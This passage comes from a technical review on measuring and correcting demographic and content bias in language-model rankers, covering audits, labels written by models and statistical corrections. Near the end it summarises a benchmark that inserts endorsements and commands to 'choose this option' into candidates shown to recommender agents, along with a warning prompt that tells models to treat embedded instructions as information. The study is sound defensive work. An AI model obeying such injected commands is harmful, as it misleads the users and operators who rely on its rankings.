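- **Significance.** A coefficient can lose significance after shrinking only slightly, or because the new controls made the estimate less precise. The method also treats rankings of the same pool under six prompts as separate evidence, so the original count of 78 is probably too high.
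- **The scale of the coefficients.** A logit measures every effect relative to the variation it can't explain. Adding a good predictor reduces that variation and makes the other coefficients larger, even if nothing else has changed.

*Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models* (Williams and Jorgensen, 2023) shows how serious the last problem can be. In data on the 2008 American election, adding controls reduced the effect of being white on voting for Barack Obama by only 8% in a logit model, but by 39% in a linear model of the same votes. In an artificial dataset with two unrelated causes, each cause had a coefficient of about 2.2 when it was in the model alone and 4.5 when both were included. The distortion is probably smaller in the Twitter/X study, because the measured features predict selection only weakly, but it would still tend to make content look less important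 than it is. Comparing predicted chances of selection instead of coefficients largely avoids the problem.

A model might also infer an author's identity from the text and use it, a possible route that none of the five levels isolates. Pagan and colleagues tested whether models could make this inference by asking them to guess authors' attributes from single posts. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, which is no better than answering "White" every time, and it recognised only 17% of Black authors. Its guesses about gender were right 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the larger group, so it could extract some information. GPT-4o mini and Gemini mostly refused to answer, but they may still be able to infer these attributes. Even correct guesses don't show that a model uses the information when ranking.

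Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure such routes as causes. They generated 60,884 résumés from American population statistics, so that gender, education, experience, names and home states went together roughly as they do in reality. Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided the effect of gender or race into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

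Qualifications here mean education and years of experience, and proxies mean names and home states. The effect through qualifications, for instance, is how much women's scores would change if they had the education and experience they would have had as men, with everything else held fixed.

Direct and indirect effects can cancel out. In six of 120 combinations of model, job, attribute and résumé format, they had opposite signs and left a total close to zero, so an auditor who looked only at the overall gap would have missed both effects. In 49 of the 80 combinations without a photo, there was a direct effect even though the résumé did not state gender or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred identity and used it. But without a photo, a model can get this information only from the text, and the analysis grouped rare categories together. Some of the "direct" effect may have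 come through details of names that were lost in the grouping.

This method gives clearer answers than shrinking coefficients do, but only if the researchers' causal diagram is right. Researchers who invent the résumés control most of what the diagram describes, but nobody has a causal diagram of why people of different ages write different posts. An experiment with rewritten posts would therefore be more convincing for measuring the effect of content.

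### When the effect changes or reverses

The wording of the prompt changed the size and direction of the skews. With text alone, the average skew across all nine attributes was between 1.0 and 1.4 points when Pagan and colleagues asked for engaging, popular or generally interesting posts. It was 2.6 points for informative posts and 3.1 for posts that would cause debate.

| Skew in points, text only | Popular | Engaging | Debate |
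|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist authors | −2.3 | −2.7 | −7.9 |
| Male authors, all models | −0.8 | +0.8 | +11.5 |
| Male authors, GPT-4o mini | −6.6 | −7.0 | +7.3 |

GPT-4o mini went from clearly favouring women to clearly favouring men when the prompt changed. The age bias also reversed, from −1.7 points when the prompt asked for popular posts to +11.5 when it asked for posts that would cause debate. Two audits that each tested one prompt could therefore both be accurate and still disagree about whether a model favours older authors.

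Asking for popular posts works less well as a way to reduce the skew once the model sees engagement figures, as it would in many real products. When the researchers added all the information, most of the gap between prompts closed. The average skew was then 3.6 or 3.7 points for the debate and informative prompts and between 2.4 and 3.1 for the others.

The measured bias can also depend on the pool of posts. In their April audit, Pagan and colleagues found that left-leaning authors gained 9.0 points and right-leaning authors lost 4.2, whereas both groups gained in November. The April pool contained far more right-leaning authors (43.4%) than the November pool, and the researchers used language models to infer authors' politics. They also tested an older Gemini model and compared the selected posts with the whole pool instead of with the rejected posts. The change of baseline can't reverse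 the sign of an effect, but any of the other differences might have contributed to the change in results, so the two studies don't show that the models' politics changed.

The gender results also suggest that a bias can change between model versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured women in April, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured men in November, though the pools differed. The shopping experiments are better evidence that an update can reverse an effect, because the position preference changed while the products stayed the same. All three models in the November study date from 2024 or 2025. Before acting on the results, a ranker's operator would have to rerun the test with its own model, prompt, metadata and posts, and repeat it after each update.

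### Judging whether the factor is legitimate

None of these measurements shows whether a preference is acceptable. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, proposes checking whether a criterion serves the decision-maker's stated goals. If a criterion doesn't serve them and systematically disadvantages a group, using it can be much the same as using group membership itself.

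By this test, the same preference can be legitimate for one prompt and not for another. Choosing posts with links makes sense when the request is for informative posts, and that was the only prompt for which links strongly predicted selection. Passing over posts that mention other users may also be reasonable, because a reply often makes little sense without the rest of the conversation. "Rank these posts" is harder to assess. The rest of that prompt specified an order from most to least relevant, but not what the posts should be relevant to, so a 27.6-point skew towards news serves no stated goal.

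Some goals have outcomes that an auditor can check, such as whether the posts a model selected as engaging did get more engagement. When the models saw only the text of the posts, their choices had almost no relationship with likes across the six prompts, which weakens the argument that their preferences predict engagement well. This test is noisy, however, because the typical post had no likes.

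Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, turn this idea into a method. They use all the available information to estimate how well each person meets the decision's goal, then compare groups at the same estimated level and check how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. Applied to 2.2 million police stops in New York, the method showed larger racial disparities in searches than a standard regression that controlled for everything on record. An auditor of a ranker could compare older and younger authors whose posts had the same predicted engagement. But past engagement already reflects unequal audiences, so the prediction would reflect some of that inequality too.

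Controlling for everything can hide discrimination because some of the controls may themselves be discriminatory. In the US case *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have reduced the measured racial gap, even though the diploma rule caused it. Similarly, an age skew isn't fair just because news explains part of it. Someone still has to justify the preference for news. Yu and colleagues count education as a legitimate qualification, although it was the unlawful criterion in *Griggs*. They acknowledge that deciding which qualifications are legitimate is a moral and legal judgement.

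It also matters whether the people affected could reasonably object. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, from the same textbook, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach applies the rule consistently, but it has no connection with winning races. The chapter argues that when the stakes are high, decision-makers owe people a good reason and a chance to challenge mistakes. An applicant can tell a loan officer that a credit file is wrong, but an author whose posts never appear in a feed may not even know that a model passed over them. The models in the Twitter/X study returned only a list of numbers. Written explanations would not have been reliable, because models can leave out attributes that affect their decisions.

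A bias also matters more when many decision-makers share it. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who rejects left-handed people. One such employer is irrational, but if left-handed people lost opportunities everywhere, handedness would become a serious basis of disadvantage. Similarly, a bias against short posts is trivial in one small app, but would matter more if several large platforms used models with the same bias, because authors couldn't easily avoid it by posting elsewhere.

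The law settles only some of these cases. American disparate impact law can prohibit a practice that harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. It applies only in certain areas, including employment and housing, so the same skew could be unlawful in a résumé screener and lawful in a social media feed. Otherwise, private companies are often free to make arbitrary decisions. European law regulates the design of feeds more closely. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommender violates the Digital Services Act because of a "rabbit hole effect", which Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported on 6 November. The case shows that a regulator can object to how a feed ranks content without first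 finding discrimination against a group, although it does not concern unequal exposure for authors.

### Whether to correct a content preference

One argument for leaving content preferences alone is that a ranker has to prefer something. If readers ask for informative posts and older people write more of them, an age skew is a side effect of doing the task well. On a narrow view of equal opportunity, similar posts should get similar treatment, and a young author's post about the news has the same chance as an older author's. Authors can also choose their topics, unlike their age. To equalise exposure between age groups, the platform would need personal data and would have to treat similar posts differently because of who wrote them. Reducing one skew could also create another. No prompt in the study removed the skews altogether.

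One reason to correct the models' preferences is that readers did not choose most of them. Nobody asked for longer or more negative posts, for example. People who write posts can't adapt to a preference they don't know about, and some differences in what they write reflect their circumstances more than their choices. A broader view of equal opportunity would discount differences that come from past injustice. This argument is especially strong for engagement figures, because a post that was overlooked earlier can be ranked lower for its low engagement and then be overlooked again.

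The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an operator can correct a preference without equalising groups. It could state what the feed is for, set a range for the share of news, and test whether length or negativity still affects selection among posts on the same topic. This would keep any age skew that the stated purpose justifies and remove the part that comes from preferences nobody can defend. A skew that survives these changes is harder to address, like the disadvantage for Black authors that remained in Claude after the controls for content. Since that group is small and the cause is unknown, the sensible next step is a larger test with more Black authors, followed by direct limits on the disparity if it holds up. Even the milder corrections require topic and tone labels for every post, and monitoring their effect on authors requires demographic labels, which platforms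 rarely have from the authors themselves.

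## Measuring bias with labels written by a model

When data lacks the labels an audit needs, auditors usually have a language model read each item and write the label. This is hard to avoid for a newly discovered bias, because nobody has annotated data for it. For example, an auditor who suspects that a ranker favours formal writing won't find posts already scored for formality. Scoring 10,000 posts by hand at 20 seconds each would take one person about 56 hours, and the next candidate bias would require another round.

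A careful reader can check a model's formality labels against the text. But people and models can only guess an author's politics or age from the posts, so a verified label has to come from another source, such as the author's own answer to a survey.

### How labelling errors become a skew

Suppose half of the authors a ranker selects belong to group A, and so do half of those it passes over. There is no skew, but the auditor doesn't know this and asks a language model to label the authors. The labeller recognises a share r of the real members and wrongly marks a share f of everyone else as members, so the audit reports:

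reported share = true share × r + (1 − true share) × f

| | Selected | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| True share of group A | 50% | 50% |
| Members recognised (r) | 90% | 70% |
| Non-members wrongly marked (f) | 20% | 20% |
| Reported share of group A | 45% + 10% = 55% | 35% + 10% = 45% |

The audit reports a skew of 10 points that doesn't exist. This can happen when the labeller relies on the same words that the ranker rewards, which makes the audit circular. If group A is left-leaning authors, a post about a strike may reveal its author's politics and also rank higher with a ranker that favours news. A left-leaning author who writes about gardening is harder to recognise and less likely to be selected.

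The same error rates can reverse a real bias. If members made up 45% of the selected authors and 50% of the rest, the audit would report 51.5% and 45%. Members' share would then appear 6.5 points higher among the selected authors, when it was actually 5 points lower.

A labeller can have high overall accuracy and still create a false skew. For example, it might correctly label every member of a group among the selected authors but only 90% of members among the rest, and never mislabel a non-member. If the ranker selects a tenth of the posts, and half the authors are members in both the selected and unselected posts, this labeller is right 95.5% of the time, but its labels show a false skew of 5 points.

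Errors unrelated to selection instead shrink the reported skew. When r and f are the same on both sides, the reported skew is (r − f) times the true one. If the labeller is right 80% of the time for members and non-members alike, true shares of 60% and 50% are reported as 56% and 50%. The skew falls from 10 points to 6, and the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many posts to detect it.

### Inferred and verified politics

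The two Twitter/X audits by Pagan and colleagues allow a rough comparison between inferred and verified labels. In the April 2026 audit, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral v0.2, labelled each author's political leaning from their profile and up to 20 posts, with instructions to answer "unknown" rather than guess. If the two labels differed, the models read more posts, and authors on whom they never agreed stayed "unknown". The November audit used authors' own survey answers. The skews below are averages for rankings based on text alone.

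| | April | November |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 279 | 1,000 |
| Left-leaning | 17.9% | 20.4% |
| Centre | None | 31.3% |
| Right-leaning | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| Unknown politics | 36.6% | None |
| Posts about news and social issues | 45% | 35% |
| Gemini version | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
| Pools of 100 posts | Random draws from 5,000 posts | Posts from a similar period |
| Baseline for the skew | Whole pool | Posts passed over |
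| Skew for left-leaning authors | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Skew for right-leaning authors | −4.2 | +2.6 |

When a ranker selects ten posts out of 100, dividing its skew relative to the whole pool by 0.9 gives its skew relative to the posts it did not select. Putting both audits on this baseline changes April's figures to +10.0 and −4.7, which makes the audits differ slightly more. They differ most on the informative prompt, which was the same in both. With that prompt, right-leaning authors lost 12.4 points in April and gained at least 5.3 in November.

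Labels could explain part of the difference. The April options included "Centre", but no author received that label. Most moderates were probably labelled unknown, and authors with that label lost 5.0 points. Centrists lost 4.9 points in November, so the two audits may have detected the same disadvantage under different names.

The left-leaning gain in April also rose and fell with the amount of news the models selected. When the prompt asked for posts that would cause debate, the share of news rose by 41.8 points and left-leaning authors gained 16.7. When it asked for popular posts, the share of news fell by 9.2 points and the left-leaning gain disappeared. This would happen if left-leaning authors really wrote more news, or if the labellers recognised left-leaning authors mainly when those authors wrote about news.

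Suppose 25% of the people who wrote the posts really leaned left and the rankers had no preference. For labelling errors alone to produce the 9-point gain, the labellers would have to recognise left-leaning authors 36 percentage points more often among selected posts than in the pool, or mislabel other authors as left-leaning 12 points more often. Differences that large are possible, but they don't seem to be the most likely explanation for the whole gain. The result could also depend heavily on a few people who posted often about politics, because only about 50 authors had the left-leaning label.

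The audits differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the change came from the labels. A direct test would have April's two labellers label November's authors, then calculate the skew twice from the same rankings, once with each set of labels. In the November study, Claude guessed authors' politics from single posts and was right 35% of the time, compared with 31% for always answering "centre". But April's labellers had an easier task, because they had a profile and many posts for each author.

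### How often model labels change a conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks with trusted labels, mostly written by people, and set up 2,361 comparisons between groups. In one, they tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They had 18 models write 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. For each comparison, they ran the same regression with the trusted labels and with the model's labels, and checked whether the results agreed at the 5% significance level.

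| Labeller | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall rate is half the sum of the other three, which gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a real difference. Random labels rarely created false differences, because errors unrelated to the groups mostly hide real ones. GPT-4o's labels created them more than three times as often, which suggests that its errors were related to the groups. Some of these "false" differences may be real, because the trusted labels also give only estimates and can miss small differences.

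Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the labellers in the April audit, which accepted a label only when two models agreed. Baumann and colleagues did not test that safeguard. Classifying the political ideology of tweets was among the hardest tasks, and some models had error rates above 65%. Error rates for detecting humour were as low as 5%.

Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average. Labelling accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the conclusions were reliable. In one task, a labeller scored 93% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, but its labels still led to the wrong conclusion for half of the comparisons. Conclusions were no more reliable on tasks where human annotators agreed.

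An auditor's choice of labeller and prompt can also change the result. In 94% of the comparisons without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. In 68% of the comparisons with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Auditors should therefore choose the labeller and prompt before they calculate any skew, and report every combination they tried.

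The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may make fewer errors. But larger models brought diminishing returns, and moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to the 70-billion-parameter version reduced the error rate by only 5 points.

### Gender labels for ranked passages

*Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) used model labels to measure gender bias in search results. Older measures count gendered words, so a passage about a boy can look balanced because it also mentions his mother. The researchers had five language models mark each passage as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral.

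They compared these labels with human ones on two collections. One had 708 documents written around gender stereotypes. The other had 893 passages from a standard search collection, which four rankers had placed in their top ten for 40 queries. Three paid annotators labelled each of those passages.

GPT-4o with written reasoning was the best labeller on the stereotype documents, agreeing with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Llama 3.1 8B was the best on the search passages, with a kappa of 0.57. The figures of 58.77% and 18.51% in the paper's abstract are improvements in kappa over a word-counting measure, not levels of agreement. Llama's accuracy on the search passages was 82%, but 71% of the passages were neutral, so a labeller that always answered "neutral" would have scored 71%.

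Small changes to the prompt greatly affected Llama's kappa on the search passages, which was 0.22 with no examples, 0.57 with one and 0.28 with three. The researchers chose the best prompt using the same passages they reported results on, so 0.57 is probably optimistic. However, the annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some passages may not have had a clear answer.

Some labellers were also more accurate on stereotypes about one gender than the other. Mixtral was right 63% of the time on stereotypes about women and 76% on stereotypes about men. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on those about women and 87% on those about men. Differences like these could make a balanced list look skewed.

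Mousavian and colleagues proposed a fairness score that uses the labels:

score = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

The weight α sets how much neutral passages matter. Exposure is each label's share of the attention the list receives, where a passage at rank i counts 1/log₂(1 + i). A wrong label at rank 1 therefore counts about 3.5 times as much as one at rank 10. But the researchers used human labels to score the four rankers on the search passages. The study shows how often model labels match human ones for individual passages, but it doesn't test whether model labels would lead to the same conclusion about a ranker.

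### Correcting an average with human labels

An auditor who can afford a few hundred human labels can use them to correct thousands of model labels. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, does this by measuring the average gap between the two on the same items. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give a formula that amounts to:

estimate = λ × (average model label on items without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on items with both

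Suppose λ = 1 and the model puts 55% of the selected posts in group A, so its labels average 0.55. People then label 400 of the selected posts, drawn at random, and their labels average 0.05 lower than the model's on the same posts. The estimate is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the 400 posts are a random sample and the human labels are right. The model's average error on those posts will then be about the same as its average error on the full set.

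The estimate's precision depends on how often people and the model disagree. In the invented example, they disagree on 15% of the selected posts. With plenty of model labels, the 95% margin of error is 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the 400 human labels alone. If they disagreed on 30% of the posts, the margin would be 5.3 points, so adding the model labels would make the estimate less precise.

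Choosing a smaller λ prevents this by giving the model less weight. With the best λ, the method is never less precise than human labels alone, and the share of human labels it saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and model labels. A model that is usually wrong can therefore also help, because the square of a negative correlation is positive. However, the auditor has to estimate the best λ from the human-labelled items, so with a small sample the method can be less precise than human labels alone.

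### A separate human sample for each side

In the invented example, the model's labels are 5 points too high for selected posts and 5 points too low for the rest. If the auditor draws one random sample of 400 posts from the whole pool, it will contain about 40 selected posts and 360 others, and the human labels will average 4 points higher than the model's. Adding 4 points to both reported shares gives 59% and 49%, which leaves the false skew of 10 points unchanged. Any correction applied equally to both shares cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other.

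Separate samples are necessary even when the labeller's errors are unrelated to selection, because the two groups can need different corrections. The labeller with 80% accuracy turned the 60% share among the selected posts into 56%, which needs a correction of 4 points, but left the 50% share among the other posts unchanged.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi describe a version for two separate sets of items, each with its own human sample and λ. They developed it to compare translation systems, but it also suits comparing selected and passed-over posts. With 400 human labels in each set and the best λ values, the margin of error for the skew in the invented example is 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 for human labels alone.

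That margin is still too wide for many audits, since typical author skews in the November study were between 2 and 5 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 3,000 human labels on each side, instead of 4,800 without the model. These figures assume that the posts are independent, so the auditor will need more labels if the same authors appear repeatedly.

### Correcting each label

Design-based supervised learning, also from 2023, applies a similar correction to every item, so that auditors can use the corrected labels in a regression. In the form that Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use, the corrected label is:

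corrected label = g + (S/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, Y is the human label, and π is the chance that the auditor sends the item to a person. S is 1 for items that a person labelled and 0 for the others, which keep the prediction g.

Suppose the prediction for a post is 1, the person says 0, and each post had a 10% chance of a human check. The corrected label is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. A label of −9 makes no sense for a single post, but this post also represents about nine others that nobody checked, and the average over all posts is still right.

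The method is "design-based" because it relies on how the auditor chose items for human checking, not on the model's accuracy. The auditor must know each item's chance of being checked, and that chance must be above zero for every item. If reviewers pick the posts that look interesting, nobody knows those chances and the correction doesn't work.

The prediction g can be the language model's label, or the auditor can train a statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other features. A more accurate prediction leaves smaller errors to correct with the human-labeled sample. The auditor trains the statistical model on some items and predicts the others, so that overfitting doesn't make these errors look smaller than they are.

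To test whether selected posts are more likely to come from group A, an audit can use the corrected label as the outcome in a regression that controls for topic or length. The conditional logit instead uses group membership to predict selection, so the corrected labels can't simply be put into it.

### When correction helps

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference. Simply replacing some model labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30% or more. Both methods lowered that rate, and confidence-driven inference brought it to about the intended 5%, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best results, with an overall error rate of about 20%.

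This seems to conflict with the promise that model labels can't make results worse. One likely reason is that the methods had to use small samples to estimate how to correct the labels. Some datasets were also so small that 1,000 human labels covered about half of the items, which left little for the model labels to add. An audit with 100,000 ranked posts would gain more from them.

Wang and Li found that correction could also increase the error. They tested labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. For the protest reports, regressions on the models' uncorrected probabilities had typical errors of 3.5 to 4.1 percentage points, and design-based correction raised them to between 4.1 and 4.3. For Qwen's labels of news sentences, correction reduced the error from 16.8 points to 11.3. An auditor can't tell without human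 labels whether correction will reduce the error, so it is reasonable to risk a small loss of precision for protection against large errors.

### Making human labels go further

One easy improvement is to ask the labeller for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, which record a 51% chance and a 99% chance the same way. In Wang and Li's tests, keeping the probabilities reduced the error after human correction for every combination of model and dataset, by 3% to 21% when they used the model's output directly as g and by 1% to 4% when they trained a separate predictor. Without human correction, probabilities beat yes-or-no labels in only five of the nine combinations.

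Another option is to have people check the items where their labels are most likely to help. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) make an item's chance of a human check proportional to the uncertainty about what a person would say, measured by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.14 for an item that a person has a 98% chance of answering yes, and 0.5 for an item with a 50% chance, so the second item is about 3.6 times as likely to be checked. Every item keeps a minimum chance of a check, and the method gives more weight to human labels on items that were unlikely to be checked.

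The method's intervals allow for repeated checks, so the auditor can stop as soon as the results are precise enough. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

That flexibility requires more labels. An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance can get a 95% interval no wider than 10 points from about 385 randomly chosen human labels. The method is therefore most useful when labels arrive gradually and stopping early matters. Baumann and colleagues also found that how researchers chose items for human labelling mattered little compared with how they used the labels.

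### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated 50,000 items, with two people labelling about a tenth of them, to see what happens when people make mistakes. The true effect of a feature on the label was 1. Correcting the machine's labels with the two people's combined label produced estimates that were far too low, and their 95% intervals never included the true value. Combining the two people's labels did not solve the problem because difficult items misled both of them.

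The overall share of positive labels was off by less than a percentage point because false positives and false negatives largely cancelled out. The errors still weakened the relationship between the label and the feature, much as the 80%-accurate labeller shrank a skew from 10 points to 6. An audit of skew depends on such a relationship, so a labeller that gets the overall share right may still be unsuitable.

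Chew and Williams propose having an expert review some of the human-labelled items. The expert is more likely to review items on which the two ordinary labellers disagree, but the other items must also have some chance of review, or mistakes that both labellers make will go unnoticed. The expert's labels correct the ordinary human labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations, the 95% intervals included the true value about 95% of the time. The typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert labels alone when the ordinary labels were reasonably good, and about the same when they were poor. A test with 116,000 Wikipedia comments, labelled for personal attacks, gave similar results.

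Expert review works well for properties such as formality or hostility, where the auditor can define the right answer as an expert's judgement under agreed rules. It is much less useful for an author's politics, because an expert who reads the same posts may rely on the same words as the model, and the corrected labels could then have the same circular error. The auditor needs answers from the authors themselves, but those who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. Even the verified panel in the November audit was older and more politically centrist than Twitter/X users as a whole.

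## Correcting bias with labels written by a model

An operator who has confirmed a bias can warn the model about it in the prompt, re-rank the model's list afterwards, or train the model on new examples. A warning needs no labels, although checking whether it worked may require them. Re-ranking needs a label for every item, because the labels determine which items move. Training needs examples of good choices, and a language model often writes part of them. Correcting an estimate with human labels doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels in re-ranking or training, because it corrects an average without identifying which individual labels are wrong.

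### Warning the model

*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three warnings about bias on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model read ten jobs or news stories from a real user's history and wrote five recommendations. The prompt referred either to "this user" or to the person by a pronoun or a role, such as "a senior citizen". The first warning told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, the second asked it to reflect on possible biases and be fair, and the third also named the attribute, such as gender.

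Like Zhang and colleagues, they measured how much the similarity to the neutral user's list varied between groups. The largest improvement came from asking Llama to reflect on bias when it recommended jobs to people of different ages. The standard deviation of the similarity fell by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. But Llama's recommendations matched the users' other job choices less well. The paper's text and the column labels in its accuracy table are inconsistent about which prompt is which. Accuracy for the age groups fell by about 11% if the text is right, and by about 29% if the labels are.

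Warnings sometimes made the bias worse. For gender in job recommendations, the gap between Gemma's most and least similar groups was 0.061 without a warning and 0.167 to 0.180 with one. When the warning mentioned gender and the prompt used "her", the models recommended more news about women's sport and women's achievements, while the lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. A woman who had been reading about the economy might find the new list more stereotyped than the original.

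*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* provides better evidence that warnings can work. The researchers built small pools of papers, products or job candidates in which one option was slightly better than the rest. In recruitment, for example, the best candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others met two. The researchers then added persuasive text to one of the weaker options, such as a recommendation from a chief executive, and calculated:

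bias success rate = pools in which the model picks the altered option ÷ all pools

The rate at which a model picks an option after a change is meaningful only in comparison with the rate before it. In one recruitment test, GPT-4o picked an option 13.0% of the time without an endorsement and 26.5% of the time with one. When the best candidate was ahead on two criteria instead of one, the endorsement raised the rate only from 0 to 0.5%. An audit that uses only easy choices could therefore miss a bias that matters in close ones.

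The warning told GPT-4o to resist popularity, authority, brand names and instructions hidden in the options. The table shows by how many percentage points the added text raised the bias success rate.

| Task | Added text | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Prestigious backing | +14.0 | +3.5 |
| Paper review | Claims of popularity | +8.0 | +4.0 |
| Paper review | A command to choose the paper | +9.0 | +3.0 |
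| Shopping | A famous brand | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| Shopping | Claims of popularity | +15.5 | +6.5 |
| Shopping | A command to choose the product | +8.5 | +1.0 |
| Recruitment | An endorsement | +14.0 | +3.0 |
| Recruitment | A famous employer or university | +11.0 | +2.0 |
| Recruitment | A command to choose the candidate | +20.5 | +8.5 |

On average, the warning reduced the increase from 12.1 points to 3.9. Besbes and colleagues got a much smaller effect by telling shopping models to ignore position, possibly because a model can find and discount a phrase such as "Best Seller", whereas a preference for the top row doesn't come from any particular phrase. A preference for news or long words might be similarly hard to remove with a warning.

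The warning named every type of bias in the table, so the results don't show whether it would protect against other types. It also told the model to treat instructions, system messages and policies as information rather than commands. A ranker that took this literally might ignore its operator's rules.

### Re-ranking with imperfect labels

Re-ranking changes a model's output without changing the model. Suppose an operator wants half of a 100-post list to come from members of group A, who wrote 300 of the 1,000 posts in the pool. Nobody knows which authors are members, so a language model labels them. It is right 80% of the time for both members and non-members.

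| | Posts labelled A | Posts labelled not A |
|---|---|---|
| Written by members | 240 | 60 |
| Written by others | 140 | 560 |
| Share written by members | 63% | 10% |

The operator takes 50 posts from each column. Members wrote about 32 of the first 50 and 5 of the second 50, or only about 36% of the list. A check that used the same labels would give exactly 50%.

The errors also affect individual authors. A post labelled A has a 50/380, or 13.2%, chance of making the list, and any other post has a 50/620, or 8.1%, chance. A random draw would give every post a 10% chance. The correction therefore lowers the chances of the 60 posts by members whom the labeller missed, and raises the chances of 140 posts by people outside the group. For example, the labeller could miss a left-leaning author who writes about gardening, and a correction meant to help left-leaning authors would then make that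 author's posts less likely to be listed.

The 36% figure assumes that the ranker is equally likely to pick posts by members and non-members with the same label. If it were half as likely to pick a member's post, members would have written about 18% of the original list and 26% of the balanced one. The correction would still help, but the true share would be only about half the share measured with the labels.

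An operator who knows the error rates can compensate by setting a higher target for the share of listed posts labelled A. If the ranker has no preference among posts with the same label, a target of 75% would bring the true share to about 50%. But the operator would need verified labels to estimate the error rates, and more of the list would go to people wrongly labelled as members.

If the bias is a preference for news, the operator can limit the share of news in the list instead. This may not remove all of a group's disadvantage, but it needs only topic labels, which people can check against the text.

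### Training on the same example with different names

In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a ranker to give the same answer whatever the user's name, an early use of this method. They began by showing that models ranked jobs and news differently for users with different names, even when the prompt didn't state gender or race. For those two attributes, names led to about two to four times as much unfairness as explicit labels such as "male" or "White".

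They then copied each training example several times, changing only the user's name, and trained Llama 2 on the copies. Using every name would have made the training set enormous, so they trained a small network to predict a user's group from the order of the items in a list, and used its predictions to choose a limited number of names.

They measured unfairness by how far each group's ranking accuracy was from the average across groups. Unfairness was 1.5% to 21% lower with their method than with the best competing method, depending on the task, attribute and list length. Their method's accuracy was 0.5% to 4.4% lower than that of the most accurate competitor.

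One of the competing methods trained Llama 2 on answers written by ChatGPT-3.5, which the researchers expected to be fairer. Unfairness was 1.6 to 3.3 times as high as when Llama 2 was trained on examples with changed names, in which the name carried no information about the right ranking. The comparison doesn't include Llama 2 before training, so the ChatGPT answers may still have reduced its bias.

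These models are old, but the idea also suits newly discovered biases. To correct a preference for formal writing, an operator could have a language model write a formal and a casual version of each post and train the ranker to rank both equally. The rewrites would need the same checks for side effects as the edits in an audit.

### Training on reasoning written by Gemini

The recommender-agent benchmark paper also trained two open models, Qwen2.5 14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 50 recruitment cases with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In ordinary cases, the reasoning explained why the best candidate was better, and in altered cases it argued against the persuasive text. The paper tested both models on 150 other cases.

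After training, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points in pools that contained persuasive or distracting text. It also rose by 3.3 points in pools without such text, so some of the improvement came from choosing candidates better in general. To isolate resistance to bias, the next table shows how many points the two models lost on average because of the added text.

| Added text | Loss before training | Loss after training |
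|---|---|---|
| An endorsement | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| A famous employer or university | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Irrelevant details | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| A command to choose the candidate | 4.0 | −8.7 |

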